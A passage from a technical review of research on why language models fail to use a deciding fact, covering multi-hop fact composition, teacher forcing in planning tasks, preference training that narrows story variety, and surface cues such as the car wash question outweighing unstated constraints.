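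The researchers traced this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers have found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A simple linear formula reproduces almost everything the upper layers do at that point. In a two-hop question, layer 5 holds only the intermediate person, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do so for facts that appeared as second hops in training, but training on single facts never requires this. This may also be why forcing the birthplaces into Llama's upper layers did not help. Those layers learned to respond to the written name "Hay", which does not appear in the two-hop question.

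To test the diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, using internal representations as input instead of tokens and adding no new combinations of facts. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had been getting wrong.

They then tried a looped transformer that runs the same four layers twice, so a fact learned in the first pass is available in the second. In its basic form, this network is no deeper than the ordinary eight-layer model, so extra depth cannot explain its higher accuracy. On questions where neither fact had appeared in any combination, looped models reached an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.84, depending on the architecture and the data, while the ordinary model was near chance. On facts in natural language, accuracy was 0.62 and 0.66. The gain was large but partial, since the same models scored 0.99 or better when both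 facts had been used in combinations. Adding trainable layers to the loop also raised accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from size.

Experiments with more natural text show that the learned skill can be narrow. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies in ordinary English for 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. GPT-2 models pretrained on the biographies answered 97% of questions about single facts but almost none that required combining facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

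The researchers then added two-hop statements about one group of people to the pretraining data and fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of that group. Two-hop accuracy rose to as much as 0.76 on the remaining quarter, but stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 for people outside the group in all nine formats they tried. Three-hop accuracy never rose above chance, even inside the group. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

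The effect of the added statements depended on their wording. Statements that named the friend in the middle left accuracy at 0.02 when used alone. Statements that left the friend unnamed raised it to 0.54 in English and 0.71 in a structured data format. If this holds for real text, an explanation that spells out every link may teach a model to write out those links but not to make them without writing.

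Despite these results, a fact doesn't always have to appear in a combination during training for a model to combine it with others. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a similar eight-layer model and changed only how the single facts were presented. They repeated each fact with a placeholder token, which put it in the position it would have as the second half of a two-hop question. Accuracy on facts that had never been part of a combination rose from near zero to perfect.

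When Venuto and Venuto gave the new format only to the isolated facts, the skill of combining facts did not transfer to them. When they removed all the two-hop examples, the model could not combine any facts. The format seems to have helped the model extend the skill from facts it had practised combining to facts it had not. The data were purely symbolic, though, and sentences in ordinary text have no fixed slot for a second hop.

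A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making two hops. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on single facts and on mapping each intermediate entity to itself, as in "Hay" to "Hay". Even a one-layer model then answered simple two-hop questions, though its training included no two-hop examples. It used a direct association between the subject and the answer, which formed as a side effect of training. Accuracy dropped as each subject took part in more relations, and when Venuto and Venuto tried the method in a more complex setting, their models did not combine facts.

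### The first step of a path

Training can also fail to teach a skill because of the inputs the model receives. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it predicted those tokens wrongly. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a small puzzle, the path-star graph, in which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to plan.

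The graph has a central start node with several arms leading away from it. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the start, and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path. Suppose one arm runs from S through A and B to C, and another from S through K and L to M. If the goal is M, the answer is S, K, L, M. The easy method is to work backwards from M. L comes before M, and K comes before L, so the first step after S must be K.

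During training, however, K is already in the model's input when it has to predict L. Only one connection leads onward from K, so the model can find L with a single lookup and doesn't need to use the goal. The same is true for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

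Once the model has learned the shortcut, only training on K could still lead it to learn to work backwards. But the feedback from K covers the whole chain of lookups. A procedure with one wrong step usually ends at the wrong node, as does one with every step wrong, so the model gets no reward for partial progress. If there are |*C*| candidate operations for each of *l* steps, the model may have to search through |*C*|^*l* combinations. With ten candidates and five steps, there would be 100,000.

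On graphs with *d* arms, the models chose the right arm about 1/*d* of the time, the same as guessing. This is again a pooled distribution, because every arm is equally likely when averaged over all the possible goals. The failure occurred in a small transformer trained from scratch, in the pretrained GPT-2 large, and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. All had fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, and the test graphs had the same shape. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

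Bachmann and Nagarajan then removed the shortcut with a method they call teacherless training. They replaced the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. This was too hard for the models to learn in most settings, but on some easier graphs they learned to find the first node without writing any steps. Those networks evidently had enough layers for the task, and ordinary training had failed to use them. Training on the path in reverse order also worked, because each node then needs only one lookup.

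*The Factorization Curse* (2024) also attributes the failure at least partly to teacher forcing, and favours training objectives that make a model look far ahead and far back in a sequence.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories could suffer in the same way. Some novels present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. The writer has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. But a model in training can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory, so it loses the evidence that the writer planned the backstory. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the model would introduce arbitrary conflicts and backstories, then force contrived resolutions on them. They did not test whether this failure of fit occurs.

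### Whether the failure carries over

An early reply, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), accepted that teacher forcing was part of the problem but noted that teacherless training did not work consistently. Frydenlund (2025) went further in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showing that small changes make the puzzle learnable with ordinary next-token training.

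One change is to place the goal anywhere along an arm instead of always at the end. When the goal is one step from the start, the model needs almost no working backwards, and each further step adds one lookup, up to the full puzzle. Varying the length of the arms and hiding some of the earlier path tokens during training help in the same way. Several of these changes leave the Clever Hans shortcut available, so the shortcut cannot be the only cause of the failure. According to Frydenlund, the original puzzle is hard because it is so minimal that it contains no easier versions of itself to learn from. More complex tasks usually contain them, so Frydenlund expects the failure to be much weaker or absent there.

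Frydenlund's models were small, with eight layers, and were trained from scratch on graphs of two to five arms. Every fix stopped working as the graphs grew. Neither side tested a large model writing a story. Still, Frydenlund's argument fits ordinary text better. Fiction is full of short set-ups that are resolved a sentence or two later, which could prepare a model for longer ones. At least one large model also picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. The conjecture about stories looks too strong if it means that next-token training cannot teach planning, though such training may teach it slowly.

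Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, make this weaker claim and extend it to open-ended tasks, which have many right answers. They start from jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline first, even though it comes last, because it connects the shoes to the spies.

One of their four tasks has this structure. Each parent has several children, and the model has to write two children of the same parent, followed by that parent. The efficient method is to pick a parent without writing it down, then choose two of its children. With 100 parents of 50 children each, a model working this way would have to learn 5,000 parent-child links. But under next-token training, the parent is easy to predict from the two children before it, so training doesn't reward the model for picking it in advance. Instead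 the model learns which child tends to follow which, and there are about 250,000 such pairs.

Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of each other. Google's Gemma 2B scored up to about five times as high when fine-tuned with a mixture of next-token and teacherless training as it did with next-token training alone. Small diffusion models, relatives of DiffusionGemma, also scored up to five times as high as next-token transformers of similar size. The next-token models lost points mostly for reproducing training examples. The researchers expect the gap to narrow with more data.

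Seed-conditioning is a new way to get varied output. Each training example begins with a meaningless string of random characters, and the model receives a new string at test time. Models trained this way gave varied and valid answers even when they always chose the most likely next token. In Gemma, seeds worked better than raising the temperature, and without seeds, sampling produced almost nothing new.

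The researchers do not fully understand why seeds help. They suggest that a seed may let the model settle on one plan before it starts, whereas sampling from the output forces it to consider many possible plans and average over them at every token. If so, seeds could add variety without the unsuitable words that a higher temperature lets in. But a model needs special training to use seeds, and they did not help diffusion models. In some tests with a small GPT-2 model, their advantage over temperature also depended on a common setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens.

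The evidence from real text is thin. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and compared how varied the summaries were at equal quality. On one of two datasets, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied, but not the smaller models'. On the other dataset, the difference was not always noticeable.

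## The view that preference training narrows the choices

On this view, when a model answers a request such as "write a story" with much the same story every time, the cause is post-training, especially the stage in which the model learns to produce the responses people prefer. A missed inference cannot be the reason, because the request contains no distant fact to miss, and thousands of names, settings and plots would suit it.

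### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave that request to four models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. They used five plain wordings and ran each 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often per million words as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. The four models were small, but Hamilton and Mimno observed that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

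Favourite names also turn up when the prompt says more. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, asked 20 models for stories in four languages, each built around five given images or words. They measured the chance that two characters, picked at random from a model's stories, share a name. If *N* is the number of characters and *c*ᵢ of them have name *i*, the chance is

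Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

With ordinary prompting it averaged 7.3%, and a model typically gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters. Popularity among real parents does not explain this, since in French 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the birth records.

Models also tend to repeat plots. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, along with stories people had written for them, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story came from a model, and the choice was between a person's story and one by a different model, human judges picked the model's story 91% of the time. When the first story was by a person, they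 picked the model's story 73% of the time, but in only 11 comparisons. Automated judges, across tens of thousands of comparisons, also found model stories much more similar to each other than human stories were.

D K and Hatzel describe the larger models as converging on a "mean" narrative, which resembles individual human stories more than those stories resemble each other. A model can produce this result without blending stories, by always choosing the most common option. In the café example, two characters drawn from the pooled distribution order the same drink 46% of the time, but a model that always chooses tea matches a random character 60% of the time.

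### Sameness across companies

The best-known study of similarity between models is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and reported on 25 models in detail. To compare two responses, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how closely the lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

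These numbers overstate the problem. Responses to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took pairs of the original responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original figures suggested. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with those for responses to unrelated requests, a comparison that the revised version of their paper describes as only a reference for the scale.

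Neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of the metaphors about time they collected from 15 newer models used a river, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity and might favour it too. The evidence from names and plots is stronger here because it includes human writing.

### How raters' taste becomes a power

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the people who rate responses. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore favour such text even when it is no better, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. A model trained on their ratings would then learn to favour it too.

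Its effect follows from the usual objective of preference training. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model gives response *y* before this training, and *q*(*y*) for the probability afterwards. The model should earn a high reward *r*(*y*) without moving too far from where it started, so training maximises

Σ *q*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

The second sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how heavily it counts. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

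−β Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / (*p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β))]

Dividing *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) by its total over all responses makes it a probability distribution. The expression then equals a constant minus β times the divergence of *q* from this new distribution. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals the new distribution, so the best *q*(*y*) is proportional to *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

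Typicality bias enters through the reward. Suppose that *r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*), where *u* is the real quality of the response and α is the weight raters give to familiarity. Since e^((α/β) log *p*(*y*)) is *p*(*y*) raised to the power α/β, the result is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(*u*(*y*)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally good responses the last factor is the same for all and drops out. Preference training then raises the original probabilities to a power above one and rescales them to sum to one.

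If α equals β, the power is two. Tea, coffee and water start at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect. For a model that has connected Vera with the caffeine rule, squaring raises water from 90% to 99%. Sharpening makes the most probable choice even more probable, which helps if the model has interpreted the context correctly but otherwise hurts.

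To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to rate a response as more helpful if a pretrained model assigned it a higher probability, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model. Some of this may be sound judgement, since two correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose may also be more predictable.

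The size of the resulting power is less certain, because the estimate of α uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. The two are the same for a one-token answer such as "tea". In a 100-token response, the average is a hundredth of the total, so a β that gives a power of 2 for the one-token answer would give only 1.01 for the longer response. The bias would narrow the choices, but this calculation does not show that it is strong enough to produce thousands of lighthouses.

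Collecting more ratings would not remove raters' preference for conventional responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include it.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing versions of one model is a more direct test, because post-training changes a network's weights but not its number of layers. *Verbalized Sampling* makes this comparison for Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity between responses, as a percentage. The pretrained model scored 22.5%, and the score was 5.3% after training on example answers and then on preferences.

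D K and Hatzel compared three versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B, taken after training on examples, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The first version's stories were the least alike. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 also made that version's stories noticeably more varied, but had little effect on the other two. They had to leave out the pretrained model because it did not write coherent stories. All such comparisons need caution, because off-topic text also counts as diverse.

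Training on examples does not always narrow a model's choices. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that responses can be more varied than the human responses they should match, depending on the model and the data, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. These results also point to preference training as the main source of lost variety.

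### Why Elias?

Sharpening favours options that were already probable, and "Elias" does not look like one of them. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data that the Allen Institute published for OLMo 3. "Elias" appears 4 times per million words in the pretraining fiction, 53 in the post-training stories and 2,428 in the generated stories. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. Frequency in the training data therefore does not explain why these words dominate.

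This result does not refute the formula, because *p*(*y*) is the probability of a response to a particular request. A model may have learned that stories an assistant writes on request differ from fiction in general, and "Elias" could be a likely name in them. Hamilton and Mimno did not measure that probability.

The quality term in the formula can also make a rare option the most common one. Suppose raters have no typicality bias but slightly prefer stories in which characters drink water, so that water earns 0.3 more reward than tea or coffee. With β at 0.1, water's weight is multiplied by e³, or about 20, and its share rises from 10%, the lowest in the pool, to 69%. The stories then lack variety, even though water was not the pool's default choice. Elias may have become common in the same way.

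Hamilton and Mimno suggest that raters or reward systems might favour lighthouses because much of the fiction in the post-training data features copyrighted characters or adult content, and alignment training may push models towards the safest stories available. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories in the example answers, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those in the reinforcement learning data. This rise fits their suggestion, but confirming it would require retraining the model without those stories and checking whether the lighthouses disappear.

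In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose instead that models repeat plots because they do not understand what plot events are for. They asked seven models to label passages of Chinese web fiction with 34 narrative functions, such as a departure or a rescue, and the best accuracy was 36.4%. But the passages came from only two authors, and a model's failure to apply unfamiliar labels is weak evidence about why its own plots repeat.

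### Asking for several answers at once

If preference training has hidden a model's variety without destroying it, a different request might bring it back. The most probable reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but a request for five jokes makes the most probable reply a list, and repeating one joke five times would be odd. Zhang and colleagues also ask the model to state the probability of each answer, a method they call verbalized sampling. A model that always picks tea when asked for one drink might then write "tea 0.60, coffee 0.30, water 0.10", and a program can pick from the list at random, using those probabilities as weights.

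The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time did. The table shows diversity scores averaged across models, along with human ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
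| Jokes, score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for most of the gain in the computed scores, but for much less of the gain in people's ratings of poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that stating probabilities worked about as well as asking for a plain list, or slightly worse. Stating probabilities is more clearly useful when answers should come up in the right proportions. Zhang and colleagues showed that when GPT-4.1 was asked to name a US state, its answers came much closer to the frequencies in web text with stated probabilities than with a plain list. For Tülu 3 after preference training, stating probabilities raised the diversity score from 5.3% to about 15%, still below the pretrained model's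 22.5%.

The idea works especially well for names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write a story with placeholders, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program then drew one of the sets. On average, this reduced the chance of a shared name by 89%. Keeping a running count and rejecting names that had come up too often increased the reduction to 95%, but used more than three times the usual number of tokens.

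Simply forbidding the 20 names a model used most was less effective, because the model began repeating other names instead. Gemma 3 27B switched to "Hemlock", and Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters, used "Zorvath" 78 times. In English, the share of characters with a name found in US records fell from 52% to 20%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help.

These remedies work less well for plots than for names. D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still much more similar to each other than to human stories. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. Their best rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images, lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but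 the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### More variety, but not a better fit

If a model missed the caffeine rule in the café example, completely undoing the squaring would only return the model to the pooled distribution. Vera would get water one time in ten instead of one time in fifty.

Experiments that restore variety by changing the model suggest that fit can even get worse. *CreativeInstruct*, a method by Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), teaches a post-trained model to write partly like its pretrained version. A program creates the training texts by combining the two models token by token. The pretrained model usually supplies the next word where it is uncertain, and the post-trained model supplies it elsewhere. Special markers surround the pretrained model's passages. After training on 12,000 of these texts, the post-trained model inserts the markers itself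 and writes more freely between them, without the pretrained model.

People rated the resulting stories as more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, one measure of the difference between stories rose from 0.31 to 0.46. But scores for relevance to the prompt fell in all five models that Sahu and colleagues tested. Llama's fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5, and Qwen3 32B's from 4.76 to 4.01. These scores came from another model, GPT-5 mini, and staying relevant to a short prompt is easier than remembering a fact from thirty pages earlier, but a drop in all five models is unlikely to be due to chance.

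Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, saw a similar trade-off with a different method. They identified the weights that matter for creative prompts but not for ordinary ones, and increased them. When the altered models suggested new uses for everyday objects such as bricks and forks, people found the ideas more original and more surprising, but less useful.

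## The view that strong surface cues outweigh the deciding fact

On this view, a model can work out the deciding fact, but a more obvious cue in the text influences its choice more. Vera gets tea because the café suggests tea so strongly that her tablets barely change the odds. In the best-known example, which spread online in February 2026, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

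### Walk or drive

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 chose walking. Over ten runs, 5 models always chose driving, 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose driving, so some people who answer quickly also get it wrong.

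Most of the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the deciding fact when it wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but it still chose walking. Sonar Pro, a model from Perplexity, sometimes correctly chose driving without using that fact, on the poor argument that producing the food a walker burns off pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

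### A shift instead of a rule

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much distance and purpose each affect the choice in seven open models. They compared the probabilities of the two answers, using the score

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score favours walking, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six.

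The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should matter for the coffee trip, but the car wash score should stay below zero at every distance. Instead, each model's preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as its preference for walking to get coffee. The two curves had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower. The same happened with a petrol station and a tyre shop.

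If *f*(*d*) is the coffee score at distance *d*, the car wash score is roughly *f*(*d*) − *c*, where *c* is a constant. The model recommends walking wherever *f*(*d*) is larger than *c*. If the constraint determined the decision, the car wash score would be negative no matter how large *f*(*d*) was.

A large shift towards driving can still be too small to change a model's answer. At 10 metres, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 26.7 for coffee and 12.8 for the car wash. The difference of 13.9 means that the purpose of the trip cut the odds of walking by a factor of about a million, but the odds started at almost 400 billion to one, so they were still about 360,000 to one in favour of walking. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.9 for coffee at 10 metres, so a modest shift was enough to bring its car wash score down to −2.1, which favours driving. The shift for the tyre shop was smaller, and GPT-OSS-120B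 still favoured walking there at 10 metres.

These scores measure the models' behaviour but don't show what causes it. The shift could come from inferring where the car has to be, or just from associating cars with driving. The first version of the paper reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. The latest version gives ratios from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and on how the researchers altered the phrases, and presents them only as a rough ranking.

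A shift can also be large enough to make a model choose the feasible option. When the question was how to get a large purchase home, four of six models did so at every distance.

### Where the errors concentrate

Li and colleagues tested 14 models on the 500 prompts of their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to see whether the problem extends beyond car washes. In most of the prompts, a tempting cue, such as nearness, speed or a low price, conflicts with an unstated constraint. Models did worst when something had to be present at the destination, like the car at the car wash, averaging 61.5% on these questions. They averaged between 81.7% and 93.3% on other kinds of constraint, such as whether a person can carry a sofa home on foot.

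In 19 of the scenarios, the researchers also varied the strength of the cue. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. The surface-cue view predicts this pattern, but some of the gain doesn't require better reasoning. In one weak-cue version, the car wash is two miles away, a distance many people would drive whatever the purpose of the trip.

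### Selectivity

Accuracy on questions like these is a flawed measure, because a program that always recommended driving would get every car wash question right. It would also wrongly recommend driving 50 metres to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter. HOB includes versions of its questions without the constraint, but they differ from the originals by about ten words on average, so the constraint isn't the only thing that changes.

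Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes the constraint and reverses the answer people prefer. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Let *p*_A be how often a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint is active, and *p*_R how often it chooses that same action when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is

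*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

If a model always recommends driving, its *p*_A and *p*_R are both 100%, so its selectivity is zero. A perfect model has a selectivity of 100 percentage points.

| | Constraint active (*p*_A) | Constraint removed (*p*_R) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 84.3 |
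| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 81.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 65.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 |

The figures for people are somewhat generous, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

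Ordinary accuracy counts only the first column, which makes every model look better than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score there, but it also chose the constraint's action 18% of the time when nothing required it. It drops from first place among the models to fourth when ranked by selectivity. GPT-5.4 usually chose the constraint's action in both versions of 29 scenarios, and the tempting option in both versions of only 8. All ten models leaned toward the constraint's action in this way.

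Here too the model defaults to the same answer in two contexts that differ in the deciding fact, but now the answer is the cautious one. The surface-cue view does not predict this, because the cue is still there and should sway the answer more easily once the constraint is gone. Perhaps models have learned to treat questions of this form as trick questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fame of the car wash question may have raised scores where the constraint applies.

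The constraints that the models missed were again mostly about presence. For these scenarios *p*_A averaged 73%, compared with 92% or more for every other kind. GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models on average chose driving only 46% of the time.

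Stating the constraint outright helped the models that missed it most often. It raised Llama 4 Scout's score 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause of similar length did. Both views can explain this, because a stated constraint is more prominent and the model no longer has to infer it.

### Prompting gains that mostly disappeared

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* reported gains from telling the model to list the conditions its goal requires before answering. Accuracy on HOB rose from 70.3% to 79.3% for Llama 4 Scout and from 81.7% to 88.0% for GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve.

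The latest version separates prompts where the constraint applies from those where it is absent, and counts an item as correct only if all ten runs are correct. The instruction raised Llama's accuracy from 28.4% to 58.2% where the constraint was absent, but lowered it from 66.9% to 57.0% where the constraint applied, which was what the instruction was meant to improve. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt.

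On CORE-100, Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break the goal into steps. Of the twelve changes in selectivity, only DeepSeek R1's gain of 4.1 points from breaking the goal into steps survived a correction for multiple comparisons. Six of the estimates were negative. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's *p*_A almost unchanged and raised its *p*_R by 4.9 points. The tests used one wording of each instruction, and several models had little room to improve where the constraint applied. Written reasoning has clearer benefits on other tasks.

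The same doubt applies to studies that used only the car wash question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0% to 85% by having it describe the situation, task, action and result before answering. Giving it details such as where the car was parked raised accuracy only to 30%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same reasoning instructions gave 100% accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used alone, but between 0% and 30% inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in products. Surrounding text, it seems, can weaken an instruction. But neither study included a version of the question in which walking is right, so their results can't show whether the instructions improved the model's reasoning or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

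Models that grade answers can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader and told it what the constraint was. In scenarios where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With neutral instructions, it made no such errors.

### Noticing the problem and complying anyway

If the deciding fact is available but carries too little weight, a model should sometimes mention it and then ignore it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for such cases with 1,145 impossible requests, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected requests that had made a model fail, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Still,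 models did worse when requests contained more irrelevant figures.

GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but complied anyway in 44.0% of its answers, and declined in only 27.1%. Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact again, without the surrounding task. Every model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

A lack of silent steps cannot explain these failures, because the model had already written that there was a problem. But a model might do an impossible calculation because training has taught it to give users what they ask for, rather than because the figures in the request outweighed the problem. The study also has no matching set of requests that could be fulfilled, so the prompts that reduced these failures may also have made models reject reasonable requests.

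### When the fact is far away

Everything in the car wash question fits into a few lines. In a long story, the deciding fact may have little influence because the model never finds it. The weight that attention gives an earlier position comes from a score for how well that position matches what the current one needs. It is *e* to the power of the score, divided by the total over all positions. If the relevant position has score *m* and *n* other positions have a score of zero, the relevant one receives a weight of

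*e*^*m* / (*e*^*m* + *n*)

Longer text reduces the attention given to weak matches more than to strong ones. Suppose that a shared word scores 12 and a looser connection in meaning scores 7. Taken separately among 1,000 other positions, they get weights of 0.99 and 0.52. Among 30,000, the weights fall to 0.84 and 0.04. This effect still matters in real networks, although they run many attention calculations side by side, and lower layers can enrich what a position represents before a higher layer calculates its attention.

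*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that share almost no words with the relevant passage. In one, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. All 13 models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half their short-text scores, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention working less well when there are no matching words.

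Vera's name appears on pages one and thirty, which gives attention a word to match, but it probably also appears on most of the pages in between. Her case is harder than the benchmark in one respect, because nobody asks which character has to avoid caffeine. The model has to look for a reason against tea unprompted.

### Finding a fact and using it

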